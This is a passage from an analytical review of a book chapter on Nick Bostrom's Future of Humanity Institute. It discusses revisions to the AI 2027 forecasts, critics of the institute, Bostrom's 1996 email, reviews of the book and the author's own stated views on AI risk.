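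The authors have moved their dates in both directions. By the interview in May 2025, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was more likely than 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75 per cent. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The authors' forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August.

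A bigger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development. At that milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

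The new forecast relies heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if this is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of their original scenario. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Some evidence also suggests that AI still lacks the judgement good research requires. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

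Ough's view of the scenario is much less clear. His summary of Chapter 13 mentions it only to identify Kokotajlo, whom he interviewed. The notes to his appearance on the podcast London Futurists list *AI 2027* among the follow-up links but don't give his opinion of it. The typeset pages of Chapter 8 are dated 21 June 2025, so the hardback went to press before any of the 2026 revisions. Treating the scenario's dates, old or new, as Ough's own would be a mistake.

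### Whether the warnings sped up AI

Ough remarks that Bostrom may have alerted bosses such as Altman to the power of AGI. This makes sense, because anyone who believes that the first superintelligence could be unstoppable has reason both to fear it and to make sure that the right people build it.

In February 2015, Altman called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. His praise doesn't show that the book led him to start the company. Emails from later lawsuits are a more direct clue, since Kokotajlo told Douthat that OpenAI's founders claimed in them to have set it up because they feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

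There is stronger evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the AI race than that Bostrom did. Ball (2025) notes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Altman has called him "critical" in OpenAI's story. Still, machine learning was advancing quickly in the early 2010s, before *Superintelligence* came out, and companies would have had good commercial reasons to pursue it without help from philosophers. The warnings probably had more influence on who joined the race and how they justified it than on whether it happened.

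Ough doesn't mention that Bostrom once argued for building superintelligence quickly. In the 2003 paper that contains the paperclip example, Bostrom reasoned that superintelligence could protect humanity from other existential risks, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. He concluded that the safest course was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

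## Critics, sceptics and Ough's own view

In *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), the book's eighth chapter, Ough spends about eight of the chapter's 32 pages on FHI's management, its closure and its troubles with Oxford. He gives about one page to a criticism of FHI's methods and none to anyone who dismisses the threat from AI. Someone can think that Bostrom ran FHI badly, or that its researchers studied risk in the wrong way, and still believe that AI might destroy humanity.

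The complaints about management mostly came from people who shared FHI's aims. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose resignation letter badly damaged the institute, told Ough in 2024 that "the world has lost somewhere special". A reader on the Goodreads page for Ough's book wanted him to draw a harsher lesson, and asked how seriously anyone should take big thinkers who "didn't have the wit to hire a competent office manager". That is a reasonable doubt about FHI's practical judgement, but a philosopher's failings in university politics have little bearing on whether he is right about AI.

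### Carla Cremer on FHI's research

Ough introduces Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, as "a softly spoken apostate". She told him that a good part of the institute's research was of low quality and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She also objected to sorting existential risks into separate categories such as AI, biological threats and climate change. She would look instead at the overall level of risk, and at the institutions and incentives that raise it.

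Ough illustrates Cremer's point with factory farming. He uses the philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger's term "production functions" for whatever generates a risk. Farms that confine billions of animals make it more likely that diseases will pass from animals to people. The farms' owners profit while everyone shares the danger, so the practice continues despite repeated outbreaks. Specialists in existential risk promote better protective equipment, which helps in a pandemic but does nothing about the farms. Cremer compared this to a brain overriding the body's signals of stress. She thought Bostrom's "autocratic leadership" had overridden similar signals at FHI.

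Ough gives FHI's usual reply in brackets, that looking upstream is valid but unlikely to bring immediate results, especially for a small institution. This answers her point about method, but nobody answers her charge that the research was poor, and she names no weak paper. Just before this, Ough quotes Seth Baum's opposite opinion, that FHI had backed up its fame with "significant research".

Cremer's approach would also fit AI, though Ough doesn't apply it there. A company that releases a powerful system early gets the revenue, while everyone shares the danger if something goes wrong. Alignment research would resemble the protective equipment, and the upstream problem would be competition between companies and between countries. That competition drives the bad ending of *AI 2027*. Someone who accepted her criticism would have no reason to worry less about AI, but more reason to doubt that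 a technical solution could be enough.

### The 1996 email

Bostrom was 23 when he sent the email to the mailing list of the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. It was part of a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. As an example of blunt speech, he gave a sentence saying that black people are more stupid than white people. He wrote that he thought it was true, denied that he disliked black people, and used a racial slur to show how most listeners would take the sentence. Ough quotes all of this, including the slur, and reports Bostrom's statement that he apologised within 24 hours.

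In January 2023 Bostrom heard that Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, was likely to publish the email. Bostrom published it first, with a new apology. (Ough says Torres found the email 17 years after it was sent, but it was about 26.) Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the email, and he called unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare deeply unfair. He said only that the question of whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was not his area of expertise. Ough reports this evasion without comment, and quotes a former FHI member who found the apology "insensitive".

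After Oxford's investigation, a university representative told Bostrom in August 2023 that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Ough quotes this verdict but gives no endnote for it or for any other part of the episode.

The verdict was about Bostrom alone, but Torres was criticising longtermism as a whole. Ough gives that criticism one sentence, saying that Torres and other critics saw the email and the apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics lay behind longtermism. He neither explains the argument nor replies to it, though his chapter contains some of the background. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and FHI's early research was mainly about human enhancement, which Torres and others regard as eugenics in a new form. Ough instead describes the early transhumanists as "vitamin-popping free spirits".

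Even if Torres is right about the movement's motives, AI could still be dangerous. The motives matter more to what people should do about it, because anyone who sets out to protect "humanity's potential" has to decide what that potential is and whose lives it includes. Torres has continued to criticise the field, including in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), which puts the word "safety" in quotation marks and describes an apparently coordinated effort to publicise Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

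### Ough and the Guardian

Ough criticises the Guardian much more sharply than he does Torres. When FHI closed, he writes, the newspaper played up Elon Musk's "single donation" and invoked "its favourite folk devil" with a headline about an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher". He adds that it revisited effective altruism's scandals.

He has a point about the headline, since Open Philanthropy gave FHI far more money than Musk did. But Ough himself calls Musk's gift the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, so a newspaper could reasonably mention it. He also retells the scandals, including Bankman-Fried's.

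The story he cites is a news report by Nick Robins-Early from 19 April 2024. Nine days later the Guardian published a longer article, Anthony (2024), *'Eugenics on steroids'*, whose headline calls FHI's legacy "toxic and contested". Ough's notes don't list it. Anthony describes the institute as renowned and writes that a number of technology billionaires praised it. Chapter 8 supports this, since Bill Gates praised *Superintelligence* and a Facebook co-founder's foundation was FHI's biggest donor. Anthony also says FHI shut "without warning". Ough's account is better on this point, because the hiring freeze had begun more than three years earlier and staff had spent much of that time looking for a way out.

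One of the two Guardian headlines associates Bostrom with an unpopular billionaire, and the other raises the subject of eugenics. Ough mocks the first accusation and doesn't mention the second, which is more serious.

### Where are the disbelievers?

Baum is the nearest thing to an AI sceptic whom Ough quotes in Chapter 8, but he studies global catastrophes for a living and disputes only the form the danger will take. The chapter also names one well-known disbeliever, Steven Pinker, who argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the desire for power. Ough doesn't mention Pinker's view of AI, and includes him only as one of several commentators, along with Stephen Hawking and Jared Diamond, whose "relative dilettantism" Baum compares unfavourably with FHI's years of work.

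For the three later AI chapters, the outline that Ough gave Tremlett names only alignment researchers and a whistleblower, all of whom take the risk seriously. The outline is short, so those chapters may still include a sceptic. But Ough called solar storms a "disputed GCR" there and John Kappenman "a doubted prophet of doom", and he attached no such warning to AI. Experts disagree about AI risk at least as much as they do about solar storms. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of the neural networks behind today's systems, has for years dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence.

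Ough knew that such people existed. When a Forum reader asked how British journalists saw effective altruism, he mentioned a "contrarian school of thought" that regards longtermists as science-fiction fantasists serving the interests of Big Tech.

Similar views have since appeared in print. The subtitle of Philip Ball's Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) calls AI doom a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich.

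Ough's history of FHI partly answers Ball. Bostrom was writing about machine intelligence as an existential risk in 2001, fourteen years before OpenAI was founded, so the industry can't have invented the idea, even if some companies now find it useful. Lennard's objection is harder to answer because it is about attention. A government can deal with present and future harms at once, but ministers have limited time, and longtermists openly argue that the distant future should come first.

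### The reviews

Steven Poole made several of these complaints in the Spectator on 16 August 2025. He thought the book had too many chapters about "AI doomers". He said their movement was "probably" just another millenarian cult, one that expects the world as we know it to end soon. He also complained that nobody in the book seemed bothered by the damage AI was already doing.

Whether four chapters on AI out of fourteen is too many depends on how dangerous AI is. Readers on Goodreads also disagreed about this. Matthew Tortora thought the book opened up when it reached FHI, while Ricardo Motti was exhausted after eight chapters of "blah blah apocalypse blah blah AI". Motti's complaint is a little odd, since the eighth chapter is the first to deal with AI at length.

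Poole's strongest criticism is of p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. He compares assigning such numbers to "blindfold darts", because nobody agrees on how to calculate them. Geologists can estimate the risk of an eruption from past eruptions, but there are no earlier superintelligences from which to estimate AI risk. A p(doom), even one given to a decimal place, is therefore a personal judgement rather than a measurement. This criticism applies to some of the people Ough writes about, but not to Chapter 8, where he gives no p(doom) for anyone.

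Poole says that everyone is guessing about AI, but then declares the other existential risks "much more dangerous in the real world", which is also a guess. In the longer version of his review, published in Australia, he accuses Ough of irrationality for treating supervolcanoes and large asteroids mainly as a problem for our descendants, when one could strike tomorrow. That is possible but unlikely. A disaster that happens at random about once every 10,000 years has about a 1 per cent chance of happening in the next century, and one that happens about once every 100 million years has about a one in a million chance. As Poole reports it, Ough's reasoning is sound, provided he means that these events are improbable and not that they happen at regular intervals.

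Some details support the cult accusation. FHI's admirers turned one of Bostrom's poems into a club anthem, its staff held a "wake", and Ough calls a critic an apostate. But cults usually offer certainty, and Bostrom told Ough that he felt more keenly than before "how profoundly we are in the dark". Cremer and Baum also disagreed with FHI's approach without leaving the study of catastrophic risk. Calling a belief cultish criticises how people came to hold it, but doesn't answer the arguments about goals and power in *Superintelligence*. Poole's main answer to those is that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or how it would behave, which, if true, is at least as good a reason to be cautious as to be unworried.

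He also describes current AI as "giant plagiarism machines" that recombine stolen work. The copyright complaint may have merit, but the description underrated what the technology could do, and it looks worse after METR's 2026 findings on how fast models are improving at work relevant to AI research.

Poole's complaint about present harms is more convincing. His examples are students who stop thinking for themselves, lawyers who cite invented cases, and artists who lose their living, and Ough discusses none of them in Chapter 8. Ough comes closest when he mentions Owain Evans's truthfulness test. Poole exaggerates when he says that nobody in the book seems to care about such things, because untruthful answers are a problem with existing systems, but one test does little to answer his complaint.

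Ten days before the review's date, Ough told Forum readers that recommender algorithms, the software that chooses what people see next on social media and video sites, were "already extractive", and that he feared more powerful AI would make this worse. Poole was wrong if he meant to include Ough among those unconcerned about present harms. His criticism of the book still holds, though, because Ough made the remark in an online discussion rather than in the book.

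The HarperCollins page for Ough's book quotes the Spectator as calling it "Darkly entertaining", which rearranges Poole's phrase "entertainingly dark", and leaves out his complaints about AI. The page also quotes the Times as calling the book "Consummate and thorough", but that praise is for the book as a whole and doesn't show what the newspaper thought of the AI chapters.

### What Ough thinks about AI

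Ough ends Chapter 8 with the words "AGI is coming, and time is short". He may be giving Bostrom's reasons rather than his own conclusion, because the sentence before explains why Bostrom now prefers short projects to books. Other passages are better evidence of Ough's own view. He writes that Bostrom and his team are "deservedly credited" with making an effective case for taking AI safety seriously, and he thinks FHI helped the world "wake up to" the dangers of AI sooner, which implies that he considers those dangers real.

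He goes further when he describes the start of the pandemic. FHI's biological risk team had drawn attention to the outbreak in Wuhan, and Ough calls what followed a grim vindication, adding that FHI had been early to sound the alarm about AI too. The comparison flatters the AI researchers, because their early warning is a virtue only if the danger is real, as Covid-19 proved it was for pandemics.

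On the Forum, Ough described the book as "a work of journalism rather than activism". He said he had no particular goals for it, though he would like to live in a world safe from global catastrophes. He admitted to one lapse, some loose talk about how stupid it is not to build more nuclear power stations. He didn't mention taking sides on AI.

Ough sounds more like a campaigner in his publicity appearances. The notes to an interview about the book, Visionary's *A few ideas on avoiding extinction*, sum up his message as a call to take the threats seriously and support the people working on them, and list "AI takeovers" among those threats. Live Forever Club's *Super-volcanos, Asteroids and Nuclear War* (2025), a summary of his conversation with Peter Ottsjö, describes AI as a problem of both misuse and loss of control, and presents foresight as a better defence than panic. Other people wrote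 both summaries, so the emphasis may be theirs.

Ough stated his own view most clearly when he answered Oscar Sykes, a Forum reader who asked whether the AI safety community was wrong about anything or had ideas that seemed far-fetched. Ough could have expressed doubt about extinction, but he worried instead that even if AI turned out to be safe "in an X-risk sort of way", it might create a world nobody would want to bring into existence. Developers often say they want AI to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ough also wanted it to be "conducive to fulfilment", though he admitted he had no idea what such an AI would look like and was wary of paternalism.

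His worry differs from Bostrom's because the recommender algorithm in his example, which keeps people watching for hours, may be doing exactly what its developers intended. Even if alignment researchers completely succeeded in making AI follow a company's wishes, the company's users might still be worse off. Ough makes a related criticism of effective altruists, who he thinks are "not very good at envisaging futures people actually want to live in".

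Ough's later work adds little about extinction. On 31 October 2025 he appeared in *Real-life superheroes and troubled institutions*, an episode of London Futurists, the podcast hosted by David Wood and Calum Chace. The episode's reading list includes *AI 2027* and an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects AGI within a few years, but the notes contain no forecast from Ough. He had once written "Can we make AI safe?" for Prospect, but the newest article on his UnHerd author page, from October 2025, is about the MAGA movement. When a Forum reader asked what a second book on catastrophic risks would cover, he said it would most likely be about whether the West was still on the right track.

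Ough gives no probability of an AI catastrophe in Chapter 8 or in his answers on the Forum, and the notes to his interviews don't contain one either. He could have borrowed one from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next hundred years, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and about one in a thousand for nuclear war. Ough discusses the book in Chapter 8 and quotes a sentence from it about the growing gap between humanity's power and its wisdom, but he leaves out the numbers.
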